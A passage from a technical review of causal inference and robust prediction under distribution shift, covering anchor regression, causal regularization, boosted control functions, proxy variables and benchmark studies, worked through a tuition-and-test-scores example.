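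The result does not help in the fully normal version of the tuition example, where higher moments carry no extra information. It applies when the lottery is a coin toss, but N is then still close to normal. The average fourth power of N is 10, compared with 12 for a normal distribution with the same variance, and an analyst would need a great deal of data to measure the difference reliably. In simulations with strongly skewed noise, the estimates approached the true slope as the sample grew, while least squares stayed biased. In small samples, the new estimates varied more than the least-squares estimates.

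If only the effect of H on X changes and H is not normally distributed, the slope is again determined in almost all cases. If the distribution of either N or H changes and the analyst does not know which, two candidate slopes remain. The Causal Dantzig table shows why, since the ratio is 1, the true slope, when the lottery disappears, but 3 when family background becomes more variable.

Kivva and colleagues do not establish how much a third environment could help. In the tuition example it helps a lot, even when all variables are normally distributed. If only k differs between systems, the two systems with k = 2 and k = 1 are compatible with any structural slope from about 0.64 to 1.47. Adding the third system, with k = −2, narrows this range to a single value.

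The scatter around the fitted lines provides the extra information. Family background adds to this scatter whether its effect is positive or negative, so the scatter is smallest where k = 0, which is where the fitted slope equals the structural one. For fitted slopes of 1.67, 1.33 and 0.33, the variances around the line are 3.67, 1.67 and 3.67. Only one parabola passes through these three points, and its lowest point is at a slope of 1, which is the structural slope.

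The calculation requires everything except k to be the same in all three systems, including the spread of the other influences on scores. If a noisier test added 1 to the variance in the third system, the lowest point would move to 1.06. This error is small, but it would be larger if the values of k were closer together.

### Synthetic environments from a single dataset

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a way to look for the structural function without recorded environments. They reweight one dataset, for example to make cases with high predictions more common, and treat each reweighted version as a synthetic environment. If a function's average squared error is the same at every level of its own predictions, this reweighting does not change its overall error. The method minimizes the usual squared error plus a penalty for variation in average squared error across prediction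 levels.

The structural function passes this check if the structural error e is independent of f(X), so the new method is useful for excluding covariates that are consequences of Y. In one simulation, the first covariate affected the outcome and the outcome affected the second. Least squares used both covariates and had a mean squared error of 2.86 on data like those it was fitted to. When the researchers changed how the second covariate arose, the error of least squares rose to between 8.9 and 13.9. The new method relied almost entirely on the first covariate, and its error stayed at about 4.0 throughout.

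Hidden confounding like that in the tuition example violates the assumption. If tuition is the only covariate and f is a rising line, e can be independent of f(X) only if it is independent of tuition, in which case there is no confounding. In the normal version of the example, the structural slope has an average squared error of 3.67 among children with average tuition and 7.67 among those with tuition three units above average. The naive slope has an average squared error of 3.67 at every level of tuition. The penalty therefore penalises the structural slope but not the naive one. Yang and colleagues show more generally that when all the variables are jointly normal, least squares minimises their criterion however large the penalty is.

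The method allows hidden confounding that involves only covariates outside f, such as a record of family holidays that does not itself affect scores. Even then, it recovers f only if no other function that passes the check has predictions correlated with e, and one dataset is generally not enough to establish this.

The method can improve predictions without recovering f. Yang and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others, then tested the predictions in 50 experiments that each suppressed a different gene. Training only on untreated cells, they reduced the largest mean squared error across the experiments from 1.113 with least squares to 0.741. However, they chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the test results, and the best choice was always the largest value they tried. They don't yet have a rule for choosing it from the training data alone.

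## Predicting in a new environment when the structural function is out of reach

Several methods are designed to predict better than the naive fit in a new environment, even when the structural function f is unknown. They protect against only some kinds of change, so the analyst has to decide which kinds are likely.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression needs a recorded variable, the anchor, that comes from outside the system and makes the data vary. It could be a region, a time period, an experimental batch or the tuition lottery. For any candidate slope b, the method splits the prediction error Y − bX into two parts. The first is the average error at each value of the anchor, and the second is whatever remains. It then chooses b to minimise

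mean square of the remainder + g × mean square of the anchor part

where g is a penalty that the analyst sets. With g = 1 the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares. A larger g penalises errors that vary with the anchor. As g grows without limit, the method approaches two-stage least squares. At the other end, g = 0 gives the slope after adjusting for the anchor.

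In the tuition example, write the slope as 1 + c. The anchor part of the error is −cA, with mean square c², and the remainder has mean square (2 − c)² + c² + 1. The sum is smallest at c = 2/(2 + g), so

slope = 1 + 2/(2 + g)

This gives 2 at g = 0, 1.67 at g = 1, 1.29 at g = 5 and 1 in the limit.

To compute the estimate, the analyst only has to take the part of each variable that the anchor predicts, multiply it by √g, and run an ordinary regression. For g = 5, this means adding 1.24 to every winner's hours and score and subtracting 1.24 from every loser's. The covariance rises from 5 to 9 and the variance from 3 to 7, so the slope is 9/7, or about 1.29.

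Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the penalised sum equals the worst-case risk over a set of shifts whose size depends on g. The tuition example shows why. If every child gets a fixed allowance a instead of a lottery result, the mean squared error is (2 − c)² + c² + 1 + a²c², which is the penalised sum with a² in place of g. Minimising the sum therefore minimises the largest error over all allowances between −√g and √g. For g = 5, the mean squared error is then at most 4.43 for allowances between about −2.24 and 2.24. The slope of 1.38 that was best for allowances up to 1.8 is the anchor regression slope for g = 1.8² = 3.24.

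| Second school system | g = 0 (slope 2) | Least squares (1.67) | g = 5 (1.29) | Instrumental (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| Fixed allowance of 1.8 | 6.24 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5 |
| Fixed allowance of 5 | 28 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |
| k = 3 | 7 | 7.33 | 8.53 | 10 |
| k = −2 | 12 | 9 | 6.39 | 5 |

At an allowance of 1.8, the slope for g = 5 does better than both least squares and the true slope. It continues to do better than the true slope until the allowance reaches about 3.5.

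The last two rows lie outside the theorem, because a change in k, the effect of family background on scores, changes the equation for the outcome, and no value of g represents such a change. The errors of 8.53 and 6.39 are well above the supposed ceiling of 4.43. The intermediate slope happens to do better than least squares if k falls, because it is closer to 1, but it does worse if k rises.

Choosing g means deciding how large a shift to prepare for. Ordinary cross-validation is unsuitable for this because it favours g = 1. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that if the data follow a bell curve, g corresponds to a quantile of the error across values of the anchor. With bell-curve lottery prizes, for example, g = 3.84 minimises the level that the mean squared error exceeds for only 5 percent of prizes, and gives a slope of 1.34. This is a reasonable way to set g if future prizes will resemble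 past ones. Otherwise, it is too cautious or not cautious enough.

### Anchors that are not instruments

If an anchor directly affects the outcome or the hidden confounder, it is not a valid instrument, and anchor regression no longer recovers f. It still protects against larger shifts of the kind the anchor produces.

Suppose there is no lottery, and the anchor is instead which of two regions of the country someone lives in. Family background is one unit above average in one region and one unit below in the other. A region whose families are one unit better off has one more unit of tuition, and its scores are three points higher. The anchor regression slope is now 1 + 2(1 + g)/(2 + g), which starts at 2.33 for least squares and rises towards 3 as g grows, moving away from the structural slope of 1.

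This is the right direction for predicting scores in a much richer or poorer region. If average family background is δ, the error is 5 + 4δ² with the structural slope, 3.22 + 0.44δ² with least squares, and 4.02 + 0.08δ² with g = 5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues plot the same pattern for shifts in a hidden confounder, with least squares slightly better for small shifts and anchor regression clearly better for medium or large ones. But an analyst who read the slope of nearly 3 as the benefit of tuition would overstate that benefit threefold.

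An anchor also protects only against shifts in the directions in which it moved the data. If there are several covariates and the lottery changed only one of them, no value of g makes the fit robust to a shift in the others.

### Two environments in place of an anchor

The system label is a poor anchor when two school systems have the same average tuition and the same average score. Every line through zero then has an average error of zero in both systems, so the penalty has no effect on the slope. This happens when one system has the lottery and the other does not, so anchor regression returns the pooled slope of 1.8 for every g.

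*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* also uses the difference in how much the variables vary. Its penalty pulls the slope towards the Causal Dantzig estimate. For these two systems, with equal weight on each, the slope is (9 + g)/(5 + g). It falls from 1.8 at g = 0 to 1.4 at g = 5, and approaches the structural slope of 1 as g grows.

The predictor is a weighted sum of the covariates, or of chosen functions of them. Among such predictors, it has the smallest worst-case risk over all environments whose averages of X², XY and Y² stay within a bound. The bound is the mean of those averages over the two training environments, plus g/2 times a measure of the difference between the two environments. This guarantee does not need a causal model, and the relation between X and Y can be nonlinear and can differ between them.

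This is robust prediction without causal assumptions, but the set of environments it covers can exclude one of the training environments. Suppose the second school system has no lottery and has k = 1. The Causal Dantzig estimate is then 2, so the slope rises from 1.6 towards 2 as g grows. In the limit, the guaranteed worst-case error is 3. Yet a slope of 2 has an error of 4 in the first school system, which supplied half the training data. That system is outside the covered set for every g, because the penalty leaves out the part of the difference in error that no choice of slope can remove. An analyst should therefore check the predictor's error in each training environment before relying on the guarantee.

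The researchers stress that the limit of their method need not be causal. In one simulation, the first of two covariates affects the outcome with a coefficient of 1, and the second is a consequence of the outcome. The second environment shifts the outcome and both covariates. The limiting coefficients are 0.44 and −0.92, whereas the causal coefficients are 1 and 0. The method needs assumptions much like those of the Causal Dantzig to recover the causal coefficients.

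Their main test used measurements of gene activity in human retinal cells. They predicted one gene's activity from that of nine others, training on untreated cells and on cells in which one of four genes had been targeted. They tested the predictions on 417 other interventions. With all 12,605 training cells, least squares had the lower error in about 75 percent of the test environments, mostly by small margins. With only 100 cells from each training environment, the new method had the lower error in about 77 percent and greatly reduced some of the largest errors.

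So the method helped most when data were scarce. The researchers explain the first result partly by the many test environments that resembled the pooled training data. Their way of choosing g could also be improved, because it minimises the penalty on held-out data rather than the prediction error, and the penalty is zero at the Causal Dantzig estimate by definition. In two of their simulations, the procedure picked the largest available value of g.

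### Boosted control functions

With many covariates and few instruments, the data often determine only part of f. Boosted control functions, from Gnecco and colleagues, use that part and fill in the rest with whatever association will stay stable in the new environment.

A linear example shows how this can work. Suppose children also read at home for R hours, where R is family background plus independent noise of variance 1, and each hour of reading adds an unknown b₂ to the score:

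Y = X + b₂R + 2H + w

The lottery changes tuition but not reading. From it, the analyst can learn that the slope for tuition is 1, but cannot separate the effect of reading from the effect of family background. Predicting scores under a different lottery doesn't require this separation, because a new lottery leaves the link between reading and family background unchanged. The analyst can subtract the effect of tuition from each score and regress what remains on reading. The resulting slope for reading is b₂ + 1, where the extra 1 comes from confounding.

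The resulting predictor, X + (b₂ + 1)R, has a mean squared error of 3 whatever prizes the lottery pays. The full structural function would have an error of 5, even if b₂ were known. Least squares on both covariates has an error of 2.6 in the original system, but with a fixed allowance a, its error is 2.44 + 0.16a², which passes 3 at about a = 1.9 and reaches 6.44 at a = 5.

Gnecco and colleagues extend this idea to curved functions. They prove that their target has the smallest worst-case risk under changes in the outside variable, and they give conditions under which the data determine the target even though f remains unknown. Their algorithm can use standard tools such as random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. It needs the outside variable for the training data but not for new cases. The outside variable may affect the outcome directly, within limits.

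Their model holds the joint distribution of the hidden influences on X and Y fixed, so it excludes a change in k and a general rise in family wealth. A programme that sets reading hours from outside would also make the predictor above fail, because reading would no longer be a sign of family background. When the outside variable is a label such as a hospital, the environments must differ only in the averages of the covariates, not in their spread. The covariate values in the new environment must have occurred in training, or the analyst must know how the function continues beyond the training values.

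Gnecco and colleagues tested the method on California house prices, with latitude and longitude as the outside variables. An ordinary model that uses location as a covariate has to extrapolate prices to areas missing from its training data. Their method instead treats location as a source of shifts in the other covariates. Its predictions were more robust under new shifts and similarly accurate otherwise.

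### What a proxy can do

In the tuition example, reported income is a noisy proxy for family background, the hidden confounder. Least squares on tuition and reported income gives slopes of 1.4 and 0.8. The table compares this fit with the two earlier slopes in a second school system.

| Second school system | Tuition alone (1.67) | Tuition and reported income | Structural slope (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
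| Unchanged | 3.67 | 2.60 | 5 |
| Every family one unit better off | 5.44 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Noise in reported income rises from variance 1 to 4 | 3.67 | 4.52 | 5 |
| k = 0 | 2.33 | 3.40 | 1 |
| k = −2 | 9 | 12.20 | 5 |

When families become richer, reported income rises too, and the fit adjusts its predictions. A proxy helps most against this kind of shift, but only if reported income reflects family background in the new system as it did in the old one. If a new form makes people answer less carefully, the proxy hurts predictions more than it helps once the noise variance exceeds about 2.7.

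The last two rows show that a proxy also makes the fit depend more on the old effect of family background, so its error grows more when that effect changes. An analyst worried mainly about a change in k should not expect even a perfect proxy to help.

A second proxy can sometimes bring f back within reach. Suppose the analyst also knows the value of each family's car, which equals family background plus separate noise of variance 1. The steps are:

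1. Predict reported income from tuition and car value. The result is 0.2X + 0.4C, where C is the car value.
2. Regress the score on tuition and this predicted income.

The second regression gives slopes of 1 for tuition and 2 for predicted income, which are the true effects of tuition and family background. Predicted income averages out the noise in reported income, so it reflects only family background. It also varies with car value, so it can differ between people who pay the same tuition.

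This works only if tuition does not affect reported income and the car does not affect the score except as a sign of family background. The errors in the two proxies must also be unrelated. If both miss the same kind of wealth, so that their errors have a covariance of 0.5, the slope for tuition comes out at 1.29. If H has several separate parts, such as money and parental ambition, the analyst needs proxies that respond to each of them. Good prediction does not establish any of these conditions, so the analyst has to argue for them from knowledge of how the proxies arose.

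### Deciding when to use a proxy

Some methods adjust the predictor using covariates and proxies from the new environment, before any outcomes are observed there. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, note that these methods assume the shift acts only through the hidden variable and does not change how the proxies relate to it. Their method drops this assumption and uses many training environments to learn when a proxy is reliable.

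In their main example, the outcome has two causes, C₁ and C₂, and only C₂ is on record. A third variable is a proxy for the missing cause:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

proxy = C₁ − C₂ + noise

All the causes and noise terms are independent with variance 1. With unlimited data from this model, a fit on C₂ alone has an error of 2, and adding the proxy reduces it to 1.5. If C₁ shifts, the proxy helps more. If extra noise enters the proxy, the error of the fit with the proxy rises, and it exceeds 2 once the added noise has variance above 2.

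The added noise is detectable because it makes the proxy more variable and weakens its correlation with C₂. Zuo and Wang's method computes summaries such as this variance and correlation in the new environment and uses them to decide which covariates to include. In simulations and two applications, it predicted better than any fixed choice of covariates they compared, although the gains were small in predicting income from census data.

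The method can learn only if the proxy sometimes failed in the training environments. Zuo and Wang also prove that no summary of the covariates is enough when two shifts affect the covariates in the same way but require different choices. A change in k is a severe case because it does not affect the covariates at all, so it can be detected only from outcomes in the new environment.

### The benchmark evidence on causal covariates

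Common advice is to predict only from covariates that cause the outcome, because other associations may not hold in a new environment. In 2024, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested this advice in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They sorted the covariates of 16 real prediction tasks by their likely causal role. Models that used every covariate predicted better than models that used only the likely causes, both in the training environment and in new ones.

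Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight datasets, including ones on hospital readmission, food stamps and unemployment. The table gives average accuracy in percent for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees.

| Covariates used | Same environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal only | 81.2 | 69.9 |
| Causal and arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 |
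| All | 85.2 | 77.0 |

Moving to a new environment reduced accuracy more with the causal covariates (11.3 points) than with the full set (8.2 points).

However, the arguably causal covariates account for 6.8 of the 7.1 points between the first and last rows. These covariates plausibly influence the outcome, but the influence is not firmly established or may run in both directions. The strict causal list was deliberately conservative and probably left out many real causes. The result is therefore strong evidence against using only a short list of certain causes, but only weak evidence for adding covariates that are clearly not causes. A neural network did slightly worse with all covariates (73.3 percent) than with the arguably causal set (73.8 percent).

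*When Shifts Happen*, the 2026 conference slides by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, gives the same figures. Paper Notes' *When Shift Happens*, an online summary of the conference paper, gives lower figures for XGBoost in new environments, but the pattern is the same: 64.4 percent with causal covariates, 72.8 percent with arguably causal ones added and 72.9 percent with all covariates.

### Is hidden confounding to blame?

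Reddy and colleagues attribute these results to hidden confounding that shifts between environments. But their benchmark compares naive fits with more and fewer covariates, and does not test the structural function. A model trained on causal covariates alone still estimates a conditional expectation, which includes the bias from any hidden confounder. In the tuition example, dropping reported income raises the slope from 1.4 to 1.67, further from the true value. The benchmark therefore gives no reason to think that an instrumental estimate of f, for example, would have done badly.

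The pattern doesn't require hidden confounding either. In Zuo and Wang's example, the missing cause C₁ is unrelated to C₂, so the fit on C₂ alone is unconfounded and has exactly the structural slope. It still predicts worse than the fit that includes the proxy. A missing cause of the outcome and a stable proxy for it are enough for the full set of covariates to predict better.

To show that hidden confounding is common in real data, Reddy and colleagues measured how the distributions of covariates and outcomes differ between environments, and found differences of every kind in all eight datasets. Hidden confounding can produce such differences, but so can other things. For example, the researchers mention that American states have different rules on who may receive food stamps. A stricter rule changes the share of recipients at a given income even if nothing unmeasured affects income. The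 researchers also asked the language model GPT-4o to list possible hidden confounders for several datasets, but its answers are hypotheses to check, not evidence.

Their measurement of concept shift cannot be right. They define concept shift as the information the environment gives about the outcome once the covariates are known. For an outcome with two values, this cannot exceed 1 bit, because 1 bit is enough to determine the outcome. They report values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight datasets. Using natural-logarithm units would not explain these values, since the limit would then be only 0.69.

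The other measurements in the same table allow a check. By the chain rule of information theory,

concept shift = label shift + conditional covariate shift − covariate shift

where label shift is the information that the environment gives about the outcome, and the other two terms are the information it gives about the covariates, with and without knowing the outcome. For hospital readmission this is 0.068 + 0.107 − 0.097, or about 0.08, whereas the reported value is 2.03. Across all eight datasets, the same calculation gives values from about 0.02 to 0.42. The published code of Reddy and colleagues relies on a general-purpose estimation library, and a method meant for continuous variables may have failed on two-valued outcomes and environment labels. Relations between covariates and outcomes probably do shift in these data, but much less than the table suggests.

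### The argument for learning each environment separately

Reddy and colleagues also offer a theorem that splits the information a model's predictions carry about the outcome into terms for the various shifts and two other terms. One is how informative the model's features are about the outcome within each environment, and the other is the information in the features that the predictions leave out. They argue that under hidden confounding the shift terms cancel, leaving only the other two, so a model should learn relationships specific to each environment instead of searching for one that holds everywhere.

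The proof for the case where X affects Y combines two inequalities. In the first, knowing the outcome does not make the environment less informative about the features. In the second, knowing the features does not make the environment more informative about the outcome. But by the chain rule, these two changes in information are equal, so both inequalities can hold only if the change is zero, which hidden confounding does not ensure. The 2026 slides still contain both inequalities.

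The theorem requires the features to be as informative within environments as they are across the pooled data. If the difference is not zero, this condition fails. It fails for the three pooled school systems whose slope reversed, where tuition explains 28 percent of the variance in scores in the pooled data but only about 8 percent within each system.

The practical advice may still be good, because information about the environment can act as a proxy for the hidden confounder, as it did when summary statistics of X restored the upward slope. But this works only if the analyst has data from environments that resemble the new one in some observable way. An analyst who has learned a separate relationship for each of ten school systems still does not know which one applies to the eleventh.

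### How methods built for new environments compare

Reddy and colleagues also tested three methods designed to cope with differences between environments. Using all covariates, all three scored lower in new environments than XGBoost (77.0 percent) and an ordinary neural network (73.3 percent). Group DRO, which minimises the largest error over the training environments, reached 72.3 percent, invariant risk minimisation 64.9 percent, and a method that penalises differences in error between environments 63.1 percent.

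These averages come from five random settings of each method. When the researchers tuned three of the methods on five of the datasets, the neural network reached 80.9 percent and Group DRO 79.6, while invariant risk minimisation stayed at 65.5. On the diabetes data, invariant risk minimisation averaged only 43 percent, with a standard deviation of 32 points between runs. Some of those runs must have failed to train properly, so the low average is partly due to the optimisation rather than the principle of invariance.

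A follow-up, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Reddy, 2026), offers a reason for XGBoost's lead. It argues that boosting, which builds a model in stages, implicitly identifies suitable environments in the data even without labels for them. This would help explain why one naive method beats another, but neither method estimates f.

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), cited by Zuo and Wang, argue that many benchmarks favour ordinary fits because their shifts leave the non-causal associations intact. The proxy table above shows that the fit with reported income would do better on a benchmark whose environments differ mainly in average family background, while the structural slope would do better on one in which k reversed. Zuo and Wang also cite work from 2024 which found that the best method often differs between benchmarks built to test non-causal associations.

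*CAFE* (2026) gives some evidence for using an approximate causal structure as a guide, rather than a strict filter, when constructing new features from the covariates. With these features, models trained on American census data from California and tested in Texas and Ohio, or trained on 2014 data and tested on 2018 data, kept between 91.4 and 95.2 percent of their original performance. In two of the three tests, a rival method that builds features from correlations did worse than the raw covariates. Under artificial shifts that left the causal mechanisms unchanged, performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as with the strongest correlation-based methods. Such shifts favor causal guidance, so the census results are more informative.
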